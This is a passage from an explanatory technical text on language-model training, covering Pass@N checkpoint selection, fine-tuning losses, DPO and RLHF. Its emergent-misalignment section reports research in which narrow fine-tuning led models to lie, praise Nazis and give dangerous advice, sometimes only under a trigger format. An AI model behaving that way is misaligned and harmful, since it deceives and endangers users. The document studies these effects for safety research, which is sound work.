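Setting β to zero gives ordinary training. A negative β raises the reward, proportionally most for tokens that already have a substantial probability, which concentrates the distribution. If one token has a true probability of 0.50 and a hundred others share the rest equally, the best fit with β = −0.25 gives the leading token about 0.53. The result is no longer a maximum-likelihood estimate. Other variants penalised tokens outside the model's top 100 or rewarded wrong tokens inside it.

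In one study, researchers pretrained models with up to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, continued the larger ones on 100 billion more, and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. Perplexity ended at similar levels under all settings of β, but models trained with β = −0.25 did better in reinforcement learning than those trained with β = 0.5, which spreads probability more widely.

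A narrower distribution can help even though coverage matters. Raising a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.53 does not make any alternative many times rarer, but putting slightly less probability on bad tokens at every step can prevent errors in many long solutions. This explanation is a conjecture, and a much stronger concentration would eventually harm coverage.

### From a shortlist to a choice

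Pass@N is easier to measure than coverage, and it predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning fairly well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints taken throughout the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints with higher Pass@N before reinforcement learning generally had higher Pass@N after it. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining data increased the gain from reinforcement learning on hard problems far more than quadrupling the model's size did.

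*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence for models that have already had supervised fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, average accuracy before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. Pass@N at large N and the loss on held-out reasoning examples were better predictors, raising the explained share by up to 50 percentage points across the paper's experiments.

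These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Measure every candidate's loss on the same new text, and drop only those that are clearly worse. A cutoff of 0.05 nats would have removed the 8-billion-parameter model that did best in Yano and colleagues' comparison. Include a checkpoint from before the learning rate decays.
2. Sample about 128 answers to each of several hundred problems like those planned for reinforcement learning, and calculate Pass@N for several values of N. Avoid multiple-choice questions, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time.
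3. Fine-tune the remaining candidates briefly on the intended data, at several learning rates. Measure both the new task and the loss on ordinary text, to see how much each model forgets.
4. If reinforcement learning will follow, measure Pass@N again on the fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning can make a model overconfident and reduce the variety of its answers.

For the second step, one set of m sampled answers is enough to estimate Pass@N for every N up to m. An unbiased estimate is 1 minus the probability that N answers picked from the m without replacement are all wrong. If 2 of 128 answers are correct, the estimate of Pass@64 is 1 − (64/128) × (63/127), or about 75%.

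With 500 problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences in Yano and colleagues' table. To distinguish between checkpoints that close, a developer needs more problems and repeated fine-tuning runs. The developer should also test the highest-scoring checkpoint on new problems, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

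## Supervised fine-tuning with the same objective

After choosing a checkpoint, a developer usually begins post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the pretraining loss to example responses.

### Conditional maximum likelihood

For a prompt x and a response y, the chain rule gives

ln q(x, y) = ln q(x) + ln q(y | x).

Fine-tuning usually keeps only the second term. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, write the loss as the average of −ln q(y | x) over the example pairs. Minimising it is maximum likelihood for the conditional distribution, and the expected loss has the same two parts as before:

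expected loss per response = H(y | x) + average over prompts of KL(p(y | x)‖q(y | x)).

Here p is the distribution of responses in the curated set. After "How do I boil an egg?", a base model may continue with another question, because web pages often list several. In the fine-tuning data, an answer follows the question, so the model that best fits the data gives an answer. That model also reproduces the writers' mistakes, the usual length of their responses and their willingness to guess.

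The fine-tuning set can be very small. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in total. Many parameter settings fit so little data almost perfectly, so the result depends heavily on the starting parameters and how long training runs.

### Masking, averaging, epochs and mixing

Masking the prompt means leaving its tokens out of the loss, although the model still conditions on them. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes this as its standard practice. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a loss on prompt tokens wastes gradient and can make the model memorise prompts. How much masking matters depends on the data. In LIMA's set, the how-to articles average 12 prompt tokens and 1,811 response tokens, so masking removes less than 1% of the tokens from the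 loss. The set's examples from Natural Instructions average 236 prompt tokens and 92 response tokens, so masking removes 72%.

Mistakes in the loss mask are easy to see in samples. A model trained on the user's turns may finish its answer and then write the user's next message. If the mask excludes the token that ends a response from the loss, the model isn't trained to stop, and its answers run on to the length limit.

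Fully masking the prompt is not always best, however. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) varied the weight of prompt tokens in the loss. When the training responses were short, weights from 0.01 to 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, while weights near 1 did better on long-answer benchmarks.

Averaging the loss per token rather than per example changes the training target more than one might expect. How-to articles are a fifth of LIMA's examples but contain about 53% of its response tokens. A per-token average therefore gives them more than half the weight, and a model might answer a simple question with a how-to article. A per-example average gives them only 20% of the weight, but answers tend to stop too early, as in the "Thanks" example. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a compromise that scales the learning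 rate with the square root of the batch's token count, relative to a baseline, so a batch with four times as many tokens gets twice the learning rate.

Fine-tuning often goes through the same data more than once. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained for 15 epochs. A model trained for too few epochs sometimes ignores the response format, while one trained for too many gives nearly identical responses when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt.

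To limit forgetting, Command A's training sometimes included a small proportion of pretraining data or a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. With too little of either, the loss on ordinary text rises, and with too much, the model learns the new responses slowly.

### When validation loss rises and answers improve

Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out question-and-answer pairs during fine-tuning. Perplexity rose with more training steps, which normally indicates overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers also rose. The researchers chose checkpoints between the 5th and 10th epochs by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

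They don't explain the conflict, but the direction of the KL divergence suggests a reason. Suppose a prompt has ten equally common good answers. Model 1 gives each a probability of 0.09 and puts the other 0.10 on bad answers. Model 2 gives one good answer 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each. Model 1's expected loss is 2.41 nats and Model 2's is 4.15, even though Model 1 gives a bad answer 10% of the time and Model 2 never does. Model 2's loss is higher because it gives nine of the good answers too little probability, which a user who asks only once wouldn't notice.

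A user who samples many answers or a developer planning reinforcement learning would miss them. That may be why Kang and colleagues found held-out loss useful for predicting accuracy after reinforcement learning.

### Overconfidence and its effect on Pass@N

Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The model had to answer directly, without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of 500 test problems solved with different numbers of samples.

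| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

The last checkpoint was best for single answers, but the first was best for drawing 256 samples. Over the four epochs, the model gave increasing probability to its most likely answer, which was usually wrong, so extra samples mostly repeated the same mistake. A 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Many of these problems have short numerical answers, so some of the success at 4,000 samples is probably lucky guessing.

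The paper illustrates the trade-off with two problems. One model gives the correct answers probabilities of 1 and 0, and another gives each correct answer a probability of 0.1. The first model solves only one of the problems, no matter how many samples it draws. The second has a Pass@1 of only 10%, but with 50 samples its chance of solving each problem is over 99%.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which they treat as equivalent to Pass@1 on the training set. That equivalence is exact only for a single problem. On these two problems, the cautious model has a loss of 2.30 nats and the confident one has an infinite loss, so choosing between them by cross-entropy on the test problems would select the cautious model. The trouble arises because the model can learn to give every training answer a probability near 1, and this overconfidence carries over to problems it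 cannot solve. Late in the first epoch, new examples from the easiest difficulty level were already lowering Pass@256, so repetition is not the only cause.

Their remedy is to replace −ln q(y | x) with

−ln(1 − (1 − q(y | x))^N),

the negative log probability that at least one of N samples matches the example response. For N = 1 this is the ordinary loss. For larger N, it multiplies each example's gradient by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes confident. With N = 256, the factor is 0.88 when the response has a probability of 0.001, 0.21 at 0.01 and only 0.00003 at 0.05. Training therefore hardly raises any response's probability far above 1/N.

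The result no longer matches the data's conditional distribution. In the simplified graph task, where one rule applied 90% of the time and the model could not tell which rule applied, the best fit with N = 8 gives the common rule a probability of about 0.58 instead of 0.9.

When the training responses included worked reasoning, the model was less overconfident and the new loss helped less. After five epochs with N = 64, the new loss raised Pass@64 from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered Pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. No single N was best for every number of samples, so a developer has to know in advance how many samples the product will draw.

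### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Curated responses often contain facts that the base model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of fine-tuning on such facts, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model now long out of date. They asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

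The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Validation accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs the model had fitted all the examples, and the unknown ones reduced test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

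| Fine-tuning data | Early stopping | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model always got right | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Facts it sometimes got right | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Unknown facts | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 |

When the training data contained only facts the base model did not know, accuracy on test questions it had always answered correctly was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs. The model seems to have learned to answer without relying on what it had already learned. The most useful training examples were facts the model got right only sometimes, so keeping only the facts it always got right is not the best policy either.

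Later work supports the general finding and adds possible mechanisms. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 analysis in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions with the kind of response that their training examples gave for facts the models hadn't known. This suggests using "I don't know" as the training response wherever the base model lacks the fact. The paper also describes a study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Developers can check for both effects by testing old facts as well as new ones, and can try to limit them by stopping training early.

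### Behaviour outside the fine-tuning data

The fine-tuning loss averages only over prompts in the data. If every prompt asks for Python code, no term in the loss depends on how the model responds to "I feel bored". Two fine-tuned models can therefore have the same loss and respond to that message quite differently, as with the impossible prompts in Reizinger and colleagues' experiment.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one task can drastically change its behavior on others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with responses that contained security flaws but no warning about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

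Two control sets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment on the original test questions, so neither coding data in general nor the insecure code alone explains the effect.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that the second control was less clean than it looked. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and tested the models with and without a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

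| Fine-tuning data | Test prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes with up to 90% insecure code | Ordinary | below 0.4 | below 2.1 |
| 20% insecure code | Python format | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code | Python format | 25.0 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code for teaching | Teaching context | 0.3 | 7.1 |

Here the prompt's format is the clue to which part of the mixture applies. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts would miss the problem, so some test prompts should imitate the format of the fine-tuning data.

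### How much models differ

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on prompts outside each dataset's subject. Their score is the rise in the rate of bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible, so an increase from 20% to 36% scores 0.2.

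| Model | Average score | Deception | Capability change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Models fine-tuned on good responses to the same prompts scored near zero. Size does not explain the differences. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability rather than a change in behaviour. Qwen3.8's score may be low because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Each combination had only one training run.

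Fine-tuning on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced an average score of 0.00 across these models on Betley's eight original questions, although discrimination still rose by 0.18. Fine-tuning on bad advice produces more misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on bad medical or sports advice, and 35% after bad financial advice.

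### Explanations for the spread

One explanation is that the base model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning strengthens an unpleasant one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They found a direction they call the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed the misalignment. These interventions are good evidence that the direction affects misalignment.

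*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in other models to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic prompts and responses based on them did. Evidently the form of the data matters as well as the characters in it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) emphasise how surprising the training data are to the model. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt greatly reduced misalignment when the model was later used without that sentence. This fits how the loss behaves. Its gradient is smaller when the prompt already makes a bad response likely, so there is less pressure to change the model's behaviour on all prompts. The protection is incomplete, because Dubiński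 and colleagues could still trigger misalignment with harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant".

Tan and colleagues also found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on responses expressing odd but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats even these tastes as signs of bad intent, but this explanation is difficult to test.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account and treat the effect as ordinary generalisation. The fine-tuned model's answers were more harmful when the test prompt was closer to the training data in the base model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They averaged scores over groups of prompts and reported the best layer of each network, which both tend to strengthen a correlation. In a more direct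 test, switching the format between advice and code while keeping the content roughly halved the misalignment rate on average. The internal direction for medical advice was also almost unrelated to the one for insecure code, which is evidence against a single persona behind every case.

These accounts overlap more than their proponents suggest, since a persona could be what nearby prompts share. None of them follows from the likelihood. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a fine-tuned model with a similar training loss but better behaviour elsewhere, and found no strong example. Such a model may well exist, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to produce it.

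### Does fine-tuning only select existing behaviour?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. On 300 prompts, people rated the answers of their model, LIMA, as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time and DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also outperformed a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%.

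This shows that a strong base model needs few examples to become a usable assistant, though further training might still improve it. The 43% includes ties, and LIMA gave unsafe answers to 6 of 30 sensitive prompts. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies do not measure how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge" and "capabilities", so supporters and critics can end up arguing about different claims. Supporters cite small datasets, small parameter changes and clever prompts, which are different kinds of evidence.

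Gekhman and colleagues' results support a weaker version of the claim. Fine-tuning mostly helped PaLM 2-S use facts it already had, but with enough epochs the model also learned every new fact in the training data and became less accurate on the old ones.

Emergent misalignment also suggests that fine-tuning selects among behaviours the model already has, because a narrow dataset brings out behaviour that the dataset never demonstrates. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of insecure code with about 200 benign examples, which would be surprising if the model had learned the harmful behaviour from scratch. Quick reversal can be misleading, though. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it largely disappeared once the good and bad responses had similar lengths. If fine-tuning does select among existing behaviours, it affects whether the model lies or encourages harm as well as the format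 of its responses.

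## Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, but developers often want it to choose among the things it has learned. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not repeat it in half of its answers. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning therefore use judgements of whole answers, with the aim of making better ones more probable.

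### Reward with a KL penalty

A reward function scores each answer. It can be a program that checks the answer or a network trained on human judgements. If training only maximises the average reward, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. For example, if one answer scores 0.91 and the rest score at most 0.90, the optimal model always gives that answer. This happens even if the reward matches human preferences perfectly.

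The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, q₀:

J(q) = average of r(y) under q − β KL(q‖q₀).

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. To find the optimum, define a new distribution

q\*(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(q\*(y)/q₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

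J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖q\*).

Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The optimum is therefore q\*, the starting distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). The appendix by Korbak and colleagues sets β to 1, while *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for any β.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 0 and 1. The table shows the optimal probability of the better answer for three starting probabilities.

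| β | exp(1/β) | Starts at 0.1 | Starts at 0.000001 | Starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.000007 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.9996 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | above 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0 |

With β = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.55 and 0.45. Reweighting multiplies an answer's existing probability, so it can't raise a probability of zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so in theory a small enough β can make any answer likely. In practice, the model learns only from answers that it samples. If the better answer has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 samples have a 90% chance of missing it.

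### The Bayesian reading and the direction of the divergence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and q\* is the posterior. If r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then q\* is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

When the requirement is a strict rule, a developer can reach the same distribution without training by discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again. If 2% of replies contain a swear word, discarding them multiplies the probability of every other reply by 1/0.98, so the relative odds of the remaining replies don't change. The Bayesian view also distinguishes two causes of a bad result. The reward may not capture what people want, or training may not get close to q\*.

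The objective minimises KL(q‖q\*), with the model as the first argument, whereas next-token training puts the data distribution first. Reinforcement learning therefore penalises bad answers heavily and lost variety lightly, while pretraining does the opposite.

Pretraining cannot use this direction, because the true probability of a generated text is unknown. Here the developer can calculate both q₀(y) and r(y) for any sampled answer. Z is unknown, but it is the same for every q, so it does not affect which q is best.

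Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises a reward. That was a reasonable reading in 2022, but several later training recipes that use checkable rewards, such as DAPO, leave out the KL penalty and still raise mathematics scores.

### Direct preference optimisation

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into predictions about such comparisons:

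P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to recorded comparisons by maximum likelihood and then trains the language model to maximise that reward, usually with the KL penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does both in one step. It takes the rearranged formula, r(y) = β ln(q\*(y)/q₀(y)) + β ln Z, and substitutes it into the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, which cancels. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a comparison is

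−ln σ(β ln(q(y⁺)/q₀(y⁺)) − β ln(q(y⁻)/q₀(y⁻))).

This is also maximum likelihood, but the data are human choices instead of text. Before training, q equals q₀, so the model predicts each choice with probability 1/2 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, for the model to predict a 73% preference, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities must change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

If many people judged the same pair and 73% chose y⁺, the loss would be lowest when the predicted probability of preferring y⁺ was also 73%. With a single judgement per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Single judgements are common because they are cheap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most comparisons used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, were each judged by only one contractor, although contractors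 agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Each DPO update moves the parameters to widen the gap between ln q(y⁺) and ln q(y⁻), giving more weight to pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

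### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the reference model, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. The following example is invented and uses β = 0.1.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
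| Before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| After | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 |

The loss has improved because the rejected answer became 400 times less likely and the preferred one only 4 times less likely. But nearly 90% of the probability is now on answers that nobody compared.

Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They showed this by training models on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless, because the probability went to variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the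 tokens that gained most.

This happens because of how the network scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score depends on how well that vector matches the network's internal state. A DPO update moves that state along the vector for the preferred token minus the vector for the rejected one. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share. The remaining vector may point towards an unrelated token, or even one with the opposite meaning.

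The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two assistant models generate pairs of answers to unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so the comparison did not show whether refusing was better than complying. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

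To find the pairs responsible, they summed the network's internal states over each answer and measured how similar the two sums were. The most similar pairs caused the largest drops in the preferred answers' probability, while the least similar pairs raised it. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates. Adding a next-token loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop in their probability, but raised refusal rates less.

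DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. A developer can detect displacement by recording both the DPO loss and the log probability of the preferred answers during training.

### Why InstructGPT kept some pretraining loss

Reinforcement learning can also damage abilities that its prompts do not test. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with RLHF, it got worse at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), at choosing sentence endings (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. They reduced this damage by adding the pretraining objective to the reward:

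average of [r(y) − β ln(q(y)/q₀(y))] over sampled answers + γ × average of ln q(text) over pretraining documents.

Here q₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, β is 0.02 and γ is 27.8. Training used eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer. Mixing in pretraining examples reduced the drops in performance on all of these tests, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on the others. People's preference for its answers hardly changed.

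A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the pretraining term. It lowered the reward considerably, and performance on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model made little difference. This is probably because the penalty covers only answers to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. If few customers ask for French translation, the penalty barely increases when the model gets worse at it. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

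The penalty was also weak. With β = 0.02, at the exact optimum, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹). Training used only 256,000 sampled answers, and this short run presumably did as much as the penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

### Perplexity after post-training

Even perfect preference training should raise a good base model's loss on ordinary text. From the formula for q\*,

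−ln q\*(y) = −ln q₀(y) + ln Z − r(y)/β.

The average loss on human-written answers therefore changes by ln Z − r̄/β, where r̄ is the average reward of those answers. If the starting model matches human writing exactly, its loss is already at the entropy floor, so any change to its distribution raises the loss. In the two-answer example, suppose people and the starting model both give the worse answer 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, training raises the model's chance of giving the better answer from 10% to 99.96%, but its loss on human answers rises from 0.325 to 7.02 nats.

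Real models show the same effect. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on web pages, encyclopedia articles, news and chat data. The RLHF versions had higher perplexity on all of these, including the kind of conversations that assistant training imitates. Fine-tuning both versions on training text from the same corpora did not close the gap.

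By contrast, the RLHF models' own text was very predictable. The most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. The most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 of 100 answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that these recurring phrases form an outline that helps a model plan a long answer, and that acting well may always require giving up some accuracy in prediction. Their models are now old and the outline idea is a hypothesis, but perplexity did rise, as the formula predicts.

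Perplexity on ordinary text is therefore a poor measure of a finished assistant's ability. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and almost certainly predicted web text better. Developers can judge pretraining by the base model's loss, but they need to test the assistant on tasks. They also need to test its calibration separately, because post-training can change it too.

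### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning on checkable rewards mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. The study compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured Pass@N, the share of problems solved by at least one of N samples, with N up to 1,024. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 samples. In a separate run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell.

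Lucky guesses do not explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same crossover. Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths, but this has weaker support because the perplexity comparison behind it used only two problems.

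The KL-penalised optimum does not predict this loss of coverage. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a success rate s becomes

s × exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s × exp(1/β)),

which is never below s. With β = 0.5, a success rate of 2% would rise to 13%, so Pass@N would improve for every N. The narrowing must come from how training falls short of the optimum. With eight samples per problem, a 2% success rate leaves 85% of groups without a correct answer, and training learns nothing from those groups. Updates on easier problems can meanwhile make the rare solutions rarer. Raising the number of samples from 8 to 32 improved Pass@N slightly. A very small KL penalty (β = 0.001) made Pass@128 much worse.

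The main opposing claim comes from ProRL, a 2025 study of much longer reinforcement learning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises ProRL's claim that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 released models, including ProRL v2, against the reasoning models they started from. Each model answered every problem eight times within a fixed token limit. Yang splits the change in Pass@1 into three parts:

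- Finishing: the model reaches an answer before the limit more often.
- Reliability: its finished answers are right more often.
- Reach: it solves problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts and half of those are right, so it scores 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and 52% of those are right, so it scores 46.8%. Of the 16.8-point gain, 15.6 points come from finishing more attempts and only 1.2 from getting more of the finished ones right.

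The table gives the average change on physics problems, in percentage points, at the token limit used in each model's training.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose starting model nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |

Average reach was only 0.3 points, and at most 2.1 on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. ProRL v2, one of the four models in the top row, owed its whole gain on physics to finishing answers within the token limit. Raising that limit often helped the starting models as much as training did. On problems where trained models had an advantage at 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and the starting models scored 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80.

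Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model with a 5% success rate fails all eight 66% of the time. Net reach could also be small because lost abilities offset new ones. Yang therefore checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up when resampled or read. The main physics set somewhat favours the starting models because it includes only problems that a related model could sometimes solve, but reach was also small on an unfiltered set.

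*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B and calls its answer decisive. The trained model led by 2.1 points with one sample and by about 4.8 with 4 to 16 samples, while the base model led with 64. However, there were only 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 points.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model can sample complete solutions, training makes them more likely. If it can do every step but rarely combines them, training has to teach the combination. If it lacks a step, it has to learn that step first. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. A complete solution then appears about once in 170,000 samples. If training raised the rate to 90%, this would count as reweighting under the formula,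 but users would call it a new ability.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, improving much on the base model may take exponentially many reward checks in the worst case. This fits the idea that rare solutions are hard to find, but it does not show how often real tasks are this hard.

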